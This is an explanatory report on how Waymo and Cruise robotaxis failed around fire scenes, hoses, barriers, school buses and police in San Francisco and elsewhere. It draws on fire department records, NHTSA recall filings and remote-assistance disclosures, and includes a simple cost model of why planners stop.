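The cars responded to people and large vehicles more reliably than to things on the ground. The car on Silver Avenue crossed a hose but stopped for a fire engine. The car at Station 2 stopped for firefighters, and the Waymo on Haight Street stopped, at least briefly, for a person standing in front of it. The cars may have failed to detect the hoses, since a fire engine fills dozens of lidar rows and training data contain plenty of trucks and pedestrians. But they would have behaved the same way if they had detected the hoses, judged them harmless to drive over, and stopped only when something solid was in the way.

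The car on Anza Street stopped and then proceeded, so it must have detected something, most obviously the hoses. If so, it either misidentified them or failed to recognize what they meant. It could also have stopped for the police officer directing traffic nearby, the firefighters at the scene, or the intersection, then moved off when that reason went away, without detecting the hoses at all. Remote staff could also have approved the path. The officer's report doesn't contain strong evidence for any one explanation.

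The car at the drill gives firmer evidence, because it stopped in front of the cones. Cones are common on city streets, so the perception system should detect them reliably. The car probably recognized them and then found a gap wide enough to drive through. A planner that treats each cone as a separate obstacle can find gaps in a row that the people who set it out meant as a barrier. The same thing may have happened at the concrete site, but the surface there was a further problem, since fresh concrete is flat and would produce lidar returns much like a road's.

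On Clay Street, even contact with the wire did not trigger a stop. The evidence about the tape is less clear. The first car probably broke it, which may have left little for the second to detect. A sandwich board is large enough for any of the car's sensors to detect, so a car that drove straight into one had presumably sensed it. But if the crew had tied the tape to the board, the car could have pulled the board along without hitting it first. The photographs don't show which happened.

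The Waymo in the Sunset District may have been unable to recognize a fire hose, as Mission Local concluded, but it never reached the hose, and a car that was unsure what lay ahead would also have approached slowly. The evidence from the Waymo on Haight Street is also inconclusive. It made a U-turn instead of crossing the hose, but either the software or someone at the company found the other route, so there is no way to tell whether the car would have stopped by itself. Its drive over the wheel chock is not good evidence either, because a firefighter had pushed the chock under a tire, where it may have been out of view of sensors mounted higher on the car.

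The companies' logs could show which of the four failures occurred. If the raw sensor data don't include the hose, the sensors missed it. If the data contain points from the hose but the list of objects has nothing there, perception discarded them. If the list has an object there but records it as the wrong type, perception misclassified the hose. If the list contains a fire hose and the planned path crosses it, the planner mishandled the information.

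### Poles, chains and gates

When a company decides that its vehicles or software have a safety defect, it has to file a recall report with NHTSA. For robotaxis the remedy is usually a software update, which the company may have installed before it files. Waymo's recall reports on collisions with objects are the closest thing to a published explanation of why its cars hit them.

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley. The Robot Report says the car was traveling at 8 mph and that the poles stood level with the road rather than on a curb. The sensors almost certainly detected the pole, since a utility pole fills many lidar rows at close range.

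Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covered 672 cars, lists four conditions that had to coincide for a car to hit a pole. The pole stood within the road, with no hard road edge mapped between it and the driveable surface. The perception system had given the pole a "low damage score". The pole was in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

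Waymo did not define the damage score. Presumably it estimates how harmful a collision with an object would be, so that a car does not brake hard for a plastic bag. If so, the system detected the pole but misjudged the harm of hitting it, an error closest to misclassifying an object.

A score like this could also go wrong for a fire hose. If it measures only damage to the car, a low score would be accurate, because driving over a hose does the car little or no harm, but it would miss the risk to firefighters who need the water. We don't know whether Waymo's software ever treated a hose this way, but it would explain a car that detects a hose and drives over it.

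*The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), a critique written after the filing, suggests that the car could probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble. The error mattered when the car pulled over, because the map made the area around the pole look like a safe place to stop. The critique also objects, fairly given how common utility poles are, that Waymo had not explained how a low score for them got through peer review, simulation and road testing.

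To fix the problem, Waymo changed how its software responds to poles and added the missing road edges to its maps. Maps work well for poles, which don't move, but they offer little protection against a hose or a line of tape that a crew put down ten minutes earlier.

The recall over chains and gates is closer to the Clay Street incident. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and asked Waymo about seven collisions with such barriers. Waymo later reported nine more, for a total of 16 between December 2022 and December 2024. None caused an injury. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covered 1,212 cars and attributed the collisions to how the system had detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS [automated driving system] responded to the detection."

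That wording covers all four failures. Waymo had the logs of its own collisions, but the public explanation does not distinguish perception errors from planning errors. The company entered "not reported" in the filing's field for the cause, as it had for the pole.

Waymo wrote that it had identified these barriers as a weakness before NHTSA began asking, and that software released on 7 November 2024 made its cars significantly less likely to hit them. The last collision on the list happened on 11 December, while the company was still installing that release across the fleet. The filing does not include the software version the car was running.

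Waymo was more specific about its December 2023 collisions with a towed pickup truck, whose motion its software had wrongly predicted. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane. Because the tow truck did not stop after one Waymo hit the pickup, a second Waymo hit it several minutes later. As on Clay Street, two cars running the same software made the same mistake in quick succession.

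A driving system can avoid an object without identifying it. It can mark any space where the sensors detect something solid as occupied, and the planner can keep the car out of that space. This should help with chains, gates and odd debris. It helps less with a hose, because the system still needs a minimum height for what counts as an obstacle. The car will drive over the hose if that height is set too high and stop for bumps if it is set too low.

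Such a system can also mishandle tape and cones. It marks them as occupied space and its planner looks for a way around them, but a route around the end of a tape line leads into the closed street.

On July 4, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo in San Francisco drove over a small firework and caught fire. Another, carrying a rider, drove over a firework without damage, according to CBS News' *Waymo looking into vehicles driving over fireworks in San Francisco*.

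### Floods and closed roads

Waymo's recalls in 2026 provide clearer examples of cars that detected a hazard and drove into it. On 20 April, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says the car detected water that might be too deep to cross "and proceeded at reduced speed". The car's sensors and perception had worked, but it slowed down when it should have stopped.

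As an immediate remedy, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report in May. Weather forecasts and maps give some warning of floods, so a company can keep its cars away from them, but this is harder with a fire that has just started.

Temporary road closures led to another recall that summer, covering 3,871 cars. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 cases of cars entering freeway construction zones. In Phoenix in April, cars drove past ramp closure signs six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction by driving between the cones that closed them off.

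Waymo said the Bay Area entries may have happened because the software failed to recognize the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A car that swerves through a line of cones to avoid another hazard has made a planning error, even if its perception system identified every cone. The remedy addressed both possibilities by improving recognition of construction zones and giving them higher priority. Cars now also slow down when they detect that they may be in one.

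The seven cars drove between cones, as a car did at Station 14's drill three years earlier, though the drill involved a different company and a much slower street. Together, these cases are the best evidence that recognizing an object is not enough when the object is there to close a road.

The problem continued after the update. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. It stopped freeway driving again in November, after California barred its cars from freeways. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One covered cars that entered a closed freeway lane and kept driving in it, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The company reported no collisions or injuries from those events.

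The other recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would normally assume that the officer was still there and that the last instruction still applied. Waymo had finished updating its cars to address this on 6 November.

Two weeks later, on the night of 20 November, a Waymo in Phoenix got in the way of officers investigating a serious crash near Glendale Avenue. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* reports that the car drove through police tape and got stuck in the intersection. In Waymo's account, which is more detailed and more favorable to the company, the car had already stopped when an officer strung tape from a traffic pole to the bumper of a police SUV. The tape then came loose and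 fell to the pavement, and the car inched forward until the officer stepped in front of it and signaled it to stop.

The two accounts differ on whether the car broke through a standing barrier. If Waymo's version is correct, the tape was no longer an obstacle when the car moved, and the perception system may have correctly detected a clear path, even though the police had closed the street.

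## Why the cars stopped and stayed stopped

In 45 of the 68 incidents in the San Francisco Fire Department file, a robotaxi was in the way. In most of these, the car had apparently detected the fire engine, or at least something large ahead of it, and stopped. When an emergency vehicle approaches with its lights and siren on, California law requires other drivers to pull over to the right-hand edge of the road, clear of any intersection, and wait there until it has passed. The robotaxis often stopped without pulling over.

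Stopping was the wrong response on 17th Street on 5 April 2022, when the Cruise car stopped beside a garbage truck and blocked Engine 12's way to a fire. The stop closed the only gap, though it would have done no harm on an emptier street. The engine could have gone around the truck if the car had kept going for a few more seconds. It is unclear from the officer's report whether the car was yielding to the engine or its own path was blocked. One superior added that he had long imagined two self-driving cars side by side at a red light, neither of which would run the light to let an engine through.

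Some cars did pull over, but late. On 21 March 2023, a Waymo turned left across the path of a battalion chief on Palou Avenue and stopped in front of him, although his lights and siren were on. It pulled over about a minute later, but by then the call was over.

### Standoffs on narrow streets

Roanoke Street has a single lane between two rows of parked cars. On 25 April 2023, Truck 11 turned into it on a Code 3 run just as a Waymo was coming the other way. The car kept coming until it was within 10 feet of the truck, then stopped next to a driveway. The officer asked the company's representative, over the car's speaker, to move it into the driveway. The representative said he understood, but the car didn't move, so the truck backed out and took another street. On the way back, the crew met a second Waymo, which had an operator aboard. He agreed that the streets there were too narrow for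 the cars and said he would recommend keeping them out.

Falmouth Street is narrow too, though it carries traffic both ways. Engine 1 was returning to its station on 24 June when it met a Waymo with two passengers. While the car blocked the engine, dispatch sent the crew to an unconscious patient at 4th and Mission Streets, and they had to reverse out and go around. The officer complained that the car did nothing except "stop and be a barrier that would not move".

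Two human drivers who meet like this usually settle it with a glance or a wave, and one of them backs up. Waymo's support staff could not reverse the car on Falmouth Street remotely. But the software could reverse in at least some situations. On 30 May, a Waymo on Noe Street backed to the end of the block and made a three-point turn while a company representative was telling a battalion chief that a person would have to come and move it.

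On 6 June, Engine 38 and Truck 5 double-parked on Jackson Street for a building alarm, leaving one open lane. Two Cruise cars, named Jingle and Milky Way, entered it from opposite ends and stopped facing each other, though no fire vehicle was trying to get past. The officer wrote that it took "a bit of time" before Jingle backed up awkwardly and Milky Way got by.

Each car had presumably detected the other. Waiting for an obstacle to move is usually sensible, but it fails when the obstacle is waiting too. This is especially likely with two cars running the same software, because they apply the same rule to mirror-image situations and need some way to decide which goes first. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith describes a larger case of this problem in December 2025, when a power outage in San Francisco left Waymos standing in intersections and traffic lanes,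 some blocking others. He argues that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats every car as independent.

The officer on Jackson Street suggested a simpler fix, programming the cars to go around the block when they come upon an emergency scene. He wrote that most people already do this to avoid a traffic jam. It would also have prevented the standoff, even if neither car could reverse well.

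### Station doors and ladder positions

The street in front of a fire station looks like any other until the station door opens. On the night of 4 May 2023, Engine 36 was leaving for a building alarm when a driverless car stopped in front of its bay. The crew got out and tried to make the car move. Three minutes after the engine had been due to leave, the battalion chief canceled the call. The car drove away only after the engine had backed into the station.

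At Station 2 on 5 June, a passenger got out of a Waymo and walked off, leaving the car blocking the bay while a patient who was short of breath waited for Engine 2. The car took more than two minutes to move. Two days later, another Waymo blocked the same bay for over eight minutes, and the engine could not take a medical call.

These should be among the easier cases to prevent, because a company can mark station driveways on its maps as places where cars must never stop or drop anyone off. Maps help less when a truck needs the street itself. On 9 May, Truck 5 had swung out to back into Station 5, with all its emergency lights on, when a Waymo came up behind it and stopped where the truck needed to go. The car kept creeping forward until the officer folded in its mirror and pounded on the window. The truck's crew eventually gave up and drove around the block, and the Waymo pulled over and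 left.

The highest-stakes case was at 1030 Post Street at 3:50 a.m. on 14 July. Fire was blowing out of a top-floor window of a fully occupied apartment building. A Cruise car was stopped in the middle of the street with its hazard lights blinking, blocking both positions from which Truck 5 could have raised its ladder. The crew waited 30 seconds, then parked on the far side of the street and worked without the ladder. The officer did not record whether anyone had needed rescuing from the upper floors.

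Even a car that correctly identified Truck 5 could have made this mistake. A planner keeps the car away from objects, but Truck 5 needed an empty piece of road. To leave that space clear, the software would have to infer that ladder trucks park close to burning buildings and that this one had not parked yet.

The Cruise car drove off as soon as Truck 5 had moved out of the way. The cars at Stations 36 and 5 had also left once the fire crews gave way. On 26 May, a Cruise car at Polk and Grove Streets left after Engine 36 maneuvered around it. The fire vehicles probably held these cars in place, with each side waiting for the other to go first. The cars may have been following a rule about emergency vehicles, or they may have been waiting as they ordinarily would when something large blocks the road.

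### Turning off the lights

Some crews suspected that the flashing lights made the cars stop and kept them from moving. An officer who watched a Cruise car stop behind Engine 6 on Waller Street on 6 August wrote that it stopped "because of the flashing warning lights". In five incidents in the San Francisco Fire Department file, crews or police switched their lights off to get a car moving.

| Date in 2023 | Place | Company | What the car did after the lights went off |
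|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June | Interstate 280 | Waymo | The officer did not say |
| 24 June | Falmouth Street | Waymo | Stayed |
| 6 August | Cesar Chavez and Kansas Streets | Cruise | Got clear, but an officer had also moved a police car out of its way |
| 11 August | Parnassus Avenue and Willard Street | Cruise | Stayed |
| 21 August | Truck 12's station on Stanyan Street | Cruise | "Eventually" drove off |

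On Interstate 280, the Waymo stopped in front of Engine 25, which was on its way to a call. The car probably moved on, since a superior noted that the crew could not read its license plate at freeway speed. On Falmouth Street, Engine 1's crew turned on the engine's lights to keep the Waymo from driving at it, then turned them off to make the situation "less complicated" for the car. The engine still filled the street, so even a car with no rule about lights would have stayed stopped.

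On Parnassus Avenue, switching off the lights did not get the car to move, and Truck 12 had to drive over the cones of a construction zone to get past. Ten days later, at the truck's own station, a car did leave after the crew switched off the lights, but only following what the officer called a significant delay. The car could have left for another reason during that delay, such as help from the company's remote staff.

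The five reports are consistent with software that gave flashing lights a lot of weight, but they can't prove that either company had a "stop for flashing lights" rule. A convincing test would be a case where a stopped car had an open road ahead and moved off as soon as the lights went out, with nothing else changed. None of the reports describes such a case.

Such a rule would not explain some other incidents. On 11 March, two Cruise cars blocked Geary Street in front of Truck 3, which was using neither lights nor siren. On 10 August, another Cruise car stood in the middle lane of Lincoln Way while Truck 12, its lights off, waited behind it. And the Cruise car that narrowly missed a firefighter on 13 July never slowed down for Truck 3's flashing lights.

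If the software did have a rule like this, its weakness would have been that it had no next step for an emergency vehicle that stayed put. A car that stops for an engine on its way to a call can go again within seconds, but an engine parked at a fire may flash its lights for an hour. On 26 July, a Cruise car stopped beside an engine on Balboa Street, where a firefighter was handling large hoses, and stayed for about 30 minutes. On 17 August, two more stopped short of a crash on Fulton Street and remained until the crew had finished.

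Turning the lights off also puts people at risk. At Cesar Chavez and Kansas Streets, firefighters were treating a police officer and another driver after a collision, and the police car that had to move was shielding them from traffic. The officer who reported it listed the missing lights and the missing police car as separate hazards. On a Code 3 run, a crew that turns off its lights loses the signal that makes human drivers pull over.

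### The price of a delay

A planner can decide to stop even when the road is almost certainly clear. A simple model illustrates why, though it is not Cruise's or Waymo's algorithm.

Suppose the car can only go or stop. Let p be the probability that going leads to a collision, C(collision) the cost of that collision, and C(delay) the cost of stopping when the way was in fact clear. Going has an expected cost of p × C(collision). Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(delay), because the delay is wasted only if there would have been no collision. The car should stop when

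p × C(collision) > (1 − p) × C(delay).

Solving for p gives the threshold above which it stops:

p* = C(delay) / (C(delay) + C(collision)).

If an ordinary delay counts as 1 unit of harm and a collision as 1,000, the car stops when the probability of a collision is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A car that estimates a 99.8% chance of passing safely will therefore stop. If the car is blocking a fire engine, so that the delay counts as 50 units, the threshold rises to 50/1,050, or about 4.8%.

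If a car estimates a 1% chance of a collision from moving, the expected penalty for moving is 10. The expected penalty for stopping is 0.99 for an ordinary delay, so the car stops, but 49.5 when a fire engine is waiting, so it moves. The sensor data and estimated risk are the same in both cases. A car can therefore perceive a scene correctly and still block a fire engine, because its planner assigns no higher a penalty to delaying the engine than to delaying a delivery van.

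The model also accounts for cars that stay stopped. A planner repeats its calculation many times a second, but it gets the same result if nothing in the scene changes. One remedy is to make the penalty for delay grow with time. At a 1% risk, the car in the example would move once that penalty rose to slightly more than 10.

Real planners have more than two options, and the best one for a car blocking an engine is usually to back up or pull into a driveway. The penalties are also debatable. If the penalty for a collision is a million instead of 1,000, which may be more accurate when people are in the road, the threshold with an engine waiting falls to 0.005%. And p is an estimate, probably least reliable around a fire, where hoses, smoke and people on foot make the street unlike most of what the software was trained on.

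Penalizing delay more heavily makes a car drive more aggressively, which is dangerous near firefighters. On West Portal Avenue on 13 August 2023, a Cruise car accelerated straight toward Engine 40 while its crew was putting equipment away, and stopped about 5 feet away.

Waymo later had trouble with the same trade-off. Its software has features meant to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. According to the company's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), an August 2025 software release changed how the system predicted other road users' behavior. Some cars then stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing, wrongly registered that they were in its way, and drove past. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. By 17 November 2025, it had updated all 3,067 cars so that getting out of the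 way no longer took priority over waiting for the bus.

The update may not have been enough. The Straits Times reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had failed, and that most of the violations under review came after Waymo had installed it. Drivers must stay where they are when a school bus flashes its red lights, but get out of the way when an approaching fire engine does. A planner needs to distinguish the two before it can set a sensible penalty for waiting.

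### What counts as a safe stop

The engineering society SAE International sorts automated driving into levels in its standard J3016. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system signals. Friedlander and Ashour classify San Francisco's robotaxis as level 4. At that level, a system that can't continue driving must bring the car to a stable stop, or minimal risk condition, without relying on a person to take over.

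That stop is meant to reduce the risk of a crash. Under the standard, pulling onto a shoulder can qualify, and so can stopping in the lane the car is already in. The Cruise car at 1030 Post might have qualified, since it was standing still with its hazard lights on and was not about to hit anything. The concept does not cover whether a ladder truck needs the space.

Smith has argued for four years that J3016 should set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He would class a car waiting for remote help as level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a proper minimal risk condition. If it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better label. The level 3 label would be awkward for a robotaxi company, because a level 3 car depends on a person and a robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat.

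The comparison with a human driver keeps the proposal from being too strict. People also stop in traffic lanes when a car breaks down or someone runs into the road, and the proposed floor would allow a robotaxi to do the same. Hard cases would remain, such as how long a competent driver would sit in front of a fire engine before backing up, but the location of a stop would at least matter. The terminology may be moving toward a weaker standard. Smith reports, with regret, that "minimal" may become "mitigated", a term that would fit almost any stop because almost any stop mitigates some risk.

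Stopping when a situation is unclear makes sense because a stationary car can't run anyone over, and a few more seconds of sensor data may resolve the doubt. Firefighters often preferred a car that stayed still. At a fire on 26th Street on 16 August 2023, an officer walked up to a Cruise car hoping it would stall. At Station 5 that July, another officer refused to let a car move until someone from the company was there in person.

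Looking for a better place to stop can also be disastrous. In October 2023, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and stopped, then dragged her underneath it as it tried to pull over out of the traffic lane. Any minimum standard that requires cars to clear the lane would have to make an exception for a car that has just hit something.

A stop that is safe for the people next to a car may be dangerous for others. On 16 April 2023, a Cruise car on Lyon Street kept Engine 5 from reaching its assigned position to supply water for a reported fire, which turned out to be a false alarm. On 20 August, a Waymo stopped and started three times at 11th Avenue and Judah Street before coming to rest in the middle of the intersection, and Truck 12 had to swerve into the oncoming lane to avoid it. A car's sensors cannot detect a patient six blocks away or a tenant on the top floor, so the car's risk estimate omits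 the danger to them unless someone has included it in the penalty for delay.

Whether a stop is reasonable or harmful depends largely on how long it lasts. Stopping for a few seconds is defensible almost anywhere. After several minutes in front of a fire engine, the uncertainty that caused the stop has usually either cleared up or become something the car can't resolve alone, and the car hinders the crew more the longer it stays. Officers recorded delays from about a minute to most of an hour. Better judgment about when to stop would have prevented some of them, but the cars also badly needed a procedure for what to do after stopping.

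### Hand signals

Human drivers often learn what to do next from the person standing in the road. City officials Friedlander and Ashour told a citizens' council in October 2023 that eye contact, simple gestures and on-the-spot conversation were much faster than any substitute the companies offered.

Firefighters still tried to signal to the cars. On Pine Street on 26 April 2023, an officer waved his arms and walked toward a Cruise car that had stopped 10 to 15 feet behind Engine 38, hoping it would go around. Instead, it moved to within about 6 feet of the engine, close to a hose and with hardly any room left to turn out. He then had Truck 5 pull up behind the car with its lights on, but that did not work either. On Missouri Street in March 2023, an officer shone a lamp at a fast-approaching car to slow it down, but it was a driverless Waymo.

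At Station 11 on 22 June, firefighters were holding back traffic while their truck backed in. A Waymo stopped, then tried to drive around them. They stepped in front of it, and it tried again. It had clearly detected people in the road, but it behaved as though they were ordinary pedestrians. To obey a firefighter, the system must also recognize that the person has authority to direct traffic, interpret the gesture, work out which vehicle it is meant for, and follow it until the person gives a new one.

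Waymo's November 2026 recall of 4,488 cars over manual traffic control involved the last of those steps. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that the recall followed a collision on 8 May 2026. Cross traffic hid the officer who had stopped the car, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* adds that the system had read the officer's signal correctly but did not retain it, and that Waymo had linked no other collision to the fault.

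The school bus incidents of 2025 had a different cause but a similar result. In both cases the car stopped as instructed, then moved before anyone had withdrawn the instruction. Shortening every stop would be a poor solution because, although robotaxis that wait too long block fire engines, these cars moved too soon.

Some instructions involve no gestures. In a "traffic break", California police cars weave slowly across all the lanes of a freeway to hold traffic back from a hazard. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* describes a video from the fall of 2026 in which a Waymo tried to pass two of these police cars on the left while workers stood on the freeway ahead, until the police moved over to block it. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police because it seemed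 obvious that they were not racing. He treats driving as partly a social activity, in which people improvise rules and others follow them. That seems right, and improvised rules are hard to reduce to a list of signals for a perception system to learn.

Emergency officials in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, told NHTSA in 2026 that Waymo's cars were getting worse at dealing with emergency vehicles. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, described "backsliding" on problems that had improved, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*, which draws on reporting by Wired. Officials complained that cars missed signals and froze. Their experience is important evidence, but the article gives no rate of failures per encounter. Waymo's San Francisco fleet grew about sixfold between mid-2024 and September 2026,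 so crews could be seeing more failures even if each car had improved.

The standoffs have continued. AutoSpies reports that on 14 September 2026, a hotel guest in Austin filmed an empty Waymo facing a fire engine that was trying to turn into the hotel's driveway with its lights flashing.

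## Remote assistance: how it resolves a failure and hides it

A robotaxi stopped in the street may be waiting for an answer from a remote assistant in another state or on another continent. If the answer is quick and correct, the car drives on, and nobody nearby learns that it needed help. A slow answer can leave the car in front of an ambulance, and a wrong one can send it past a stopped school bus.

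### One request, from question to answer

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the company's public explanation of its remote assistance, describes a case in which a robotaxi reaches a construction site with an unusual pattern of cones and its software cannot determine which lane they close. The car sends a question to a remote assistant, who confirms which lane is closed, and the car's planning software then takes it through the other lane.

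In a letter to Senator Edward Markey dated 17 February 2026, Waymo said that its software requests help in ambiguous situations even when it could confidently proceed. But its remote assistants don't watch the cars for signs of trouble, so a mistake that the software doesn't flag as uncertain, such as discarding a fire hose as part of the road, produces no request.

The assistant sees live pictures from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional drawing of what the car detects around it, and can rewind the feeds. A hose that is missing from the drawing may still be obvious in a camera image.

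Some questions are trivial, such as whether a passenger has left the car dirty. For harder ones, the assistant can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path around an obstacle. Waymo sends each request only to an assistant certified to handle that type. The car checks a proposed path against what its sensors detect and can reject it or wait. In one Waymo video, a car waited because a cyclist was about to enter the proposed path.

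In another of Waymo's examples, a car is on a blocked, narrow street. Its software normally avoids private driveways, but an assistant guides it to use one so that a truck can pass. Truck 11's officer asked for much the same thing on Roanoke Street in April 2023. The company's representative agreed, but the car stayed where it was.

The car still controls its own driving while a request is open. Waymo told Markey that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone replies. Smith would classify a robotaxi by what it does while it waits for an answer, but he wrote in 2025 that he did not know what Waymo's cars did. In a filing to the CPUC (2026), Waymo wrote that a car that sends a request about a dead traffic light waits until an assistant has dealt with it. The car may therefore stand at the intersection during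 that time.

### Advice and remote driving

Remote assistance differs from remote driving, in which a person steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance. Cruise and Waymo both described their staff as assistants. Cruise's staff supplied "wayfinding intel", according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*, and Waymo wrote that it had never used remote driving.

Other companies set different limits on remote driving. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, designed its system so that nobody can drive a truck remotely. Tesla lets remote staff drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report based on letters from seven companies.

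One Waymo tool comes close to remote driving. If a car stops in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specialist can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph with a fixed steering angle until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. It belongs to the Event Response Team, a US-based group that also deals with collisions, police and towing. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that only this team could move a stopped vehicle. The tool would not have helped on Roanoke Street, because Waymo built it to move cars onto a shoulder.

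A company can tolerate more latency, or transmission delay, when its remote staff advise a car than when they drive it. Waymo's median one-way latency is about 150 milliseconds to its US centers and 250 to those abroad. A car traveling at 25 mph covers 1.7 meters in the shorter time and 2.8 in the longer. A remote driver would therefore see the road from where the car had been, and each command would take more time to reach it. A quarter of a second hardly matters when a stationary car is waiting for a yes or a no.

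Markey's office treats these latencies as a safety risk. It cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that neither research nor any federal standard has set a latency limit for remote assistance. Waymo gave no worst-case figure, which would be useful. Still, most of the delay that matters on the street comes from finding a free assistant and waiting for them to study the scene.

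### Request rates and staffing

In November 2023, after losing its permits, Cruise disclosed how often its cars received remote help. The New York Times had reported that workers intervened every 2.5 to five miles. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied online that its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time, as Gizmodo reported. A spokesperson put the rate at one session every four to five miles, according to CNBC's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023).

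Vogt added that some sessions involved no person. Cruise's software often opened a session before it was clear that the car needed help, and the car often resolved the problem before anyone looked. Many others were confirmations that took seconds. A few took longer and involved guiding the car through a difficult spot.

Cruise had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. If each minute of assistance had occupied one assistant, the assistants would have been busy 30 to 80% of the time. That leaves spare capacity for an ordinary busy spell, but little at the upper end if many cars need help at once.

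Waymo published its remote assistance staffing in February 2026, after its chief safety officer told a Senate committee that some assistants worked in the Philippines. About 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, supporting about 3,000 cars. Roughly half worked in Arizona and Michigan, and half in two Philippine cities. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) includes the Event Response Team in the 70.

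That works out to one assistant for every 43 cars, although some of the cars would have been parked or charging. The ratio is hard to compare with Cruise's because Cruise ran different software from an earlier generation. Distance is a better guide to the workload. Waymo's cars drove more than 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for every hour an assistant was on duty. If they had opened sessions as often as Cruise's cars did in 2023, each assistant would have received a new one every 42 to 53 seconds. A staff of 70 could keep up only if most sessions were very short or ended without a person's involvement, as both companies said they did.

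Waymo did not disclose its request rate. It told Markey that the rate per mile had fallen substantially, that it tracked requests by city and time of day, and that the numbers were trade secrets. The other six companies also refused to disclose how often their assistants intervened.

### What a quick answer hides

Suppose a robotaxi detects a long, low object across the road and cannot classify it. The car stops and sends a request to a remote assistant. Four seconds later the assistant recognizes a fire hose and marks the street as closed, and the car turns around. The perception system failed to recognize the hose, but the only evidence is in the company's logs. A firefighter watching might conclude that the car had handled the scene well.

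If the remote assistant takes four minutes instead, the same failure causes an unplanned stop. People can see the car, and somebody may call 911 or fill in a form, but they can't tell that a hose caused it to stop.

| What happens after the request | What people outside the company may see |
|---|---|
| The car resolves the question itself | Nothing |
| An assistant answers correctly within seconds | Nothing, or a short pause |
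| The answer takes minutes | A stopped car and a delay |
| The answer is wrong, but the car hits nothing | A violation or a near miss, if someone records it |
| The car hits a person or an object | A collision, and possibly a crash report |

Only the situation in the last row is likely to produce a crash record, which may then lead to an account of what the assistant did. After a Waymo traveling at 17 mph hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, opened an investigation. The NTSB reported that a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the curb. There is no such account when an assistant guides a car to the curb during an ordinary trip.

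The fire department's file would not include cases where a car failed to recognize an object and a remote assistant resolved the problem in seconds. Some of the cars that blocked the way may have been waiting for someone to identify an object, in which case the file lists a recognition failure as a stop. The cars that drove over hoses may be the ones whose software was not uncertain enough to request help. The true share of recognition failures could therefore be well above the 10 to 16% of incidents that involved hoses, tape and similar objects, but we can't estimate it without the request logs.

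To measure this, an outsider would need the number of requests per mile, the cause of each request (such as a strange object, a blocked lane or a dirty seat), and how long each car waited. An average wait is not enough, because it can hide long waits. A fleet that drove 4 million miles a week and sent one request every 20 miles would send 200,000 requests a week. If 99% of the answers took five seconds and 1% took three minutes, the average would be under seven seconds, but cars would still wait three minutes 2,000 times a week.

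California's data now provide a partial record of remote assistance. Hubbard's count of remote assistance stops shows roughly how many occur, but it does not separate them by cause or show how long each car waited. It presumably also leaves out requests that cars sent while moving.

Waymo argued to Markey that a raw count of requests is not material to judging its system, because the cars resolve most of them alone. That is a fair objection to using the count by itself, and a good reason to publish a breakdown showing how many requests a person answered and how many of those answers changed what the car did. According to his office, Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and said he was working on legislation.

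### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. An empty Waymo heading east was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo that sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the Waymo on its right. An assistant in Novi answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. A vehicle behind it followed. The account is preliminary and does not yet explain why the assistant answered "No".

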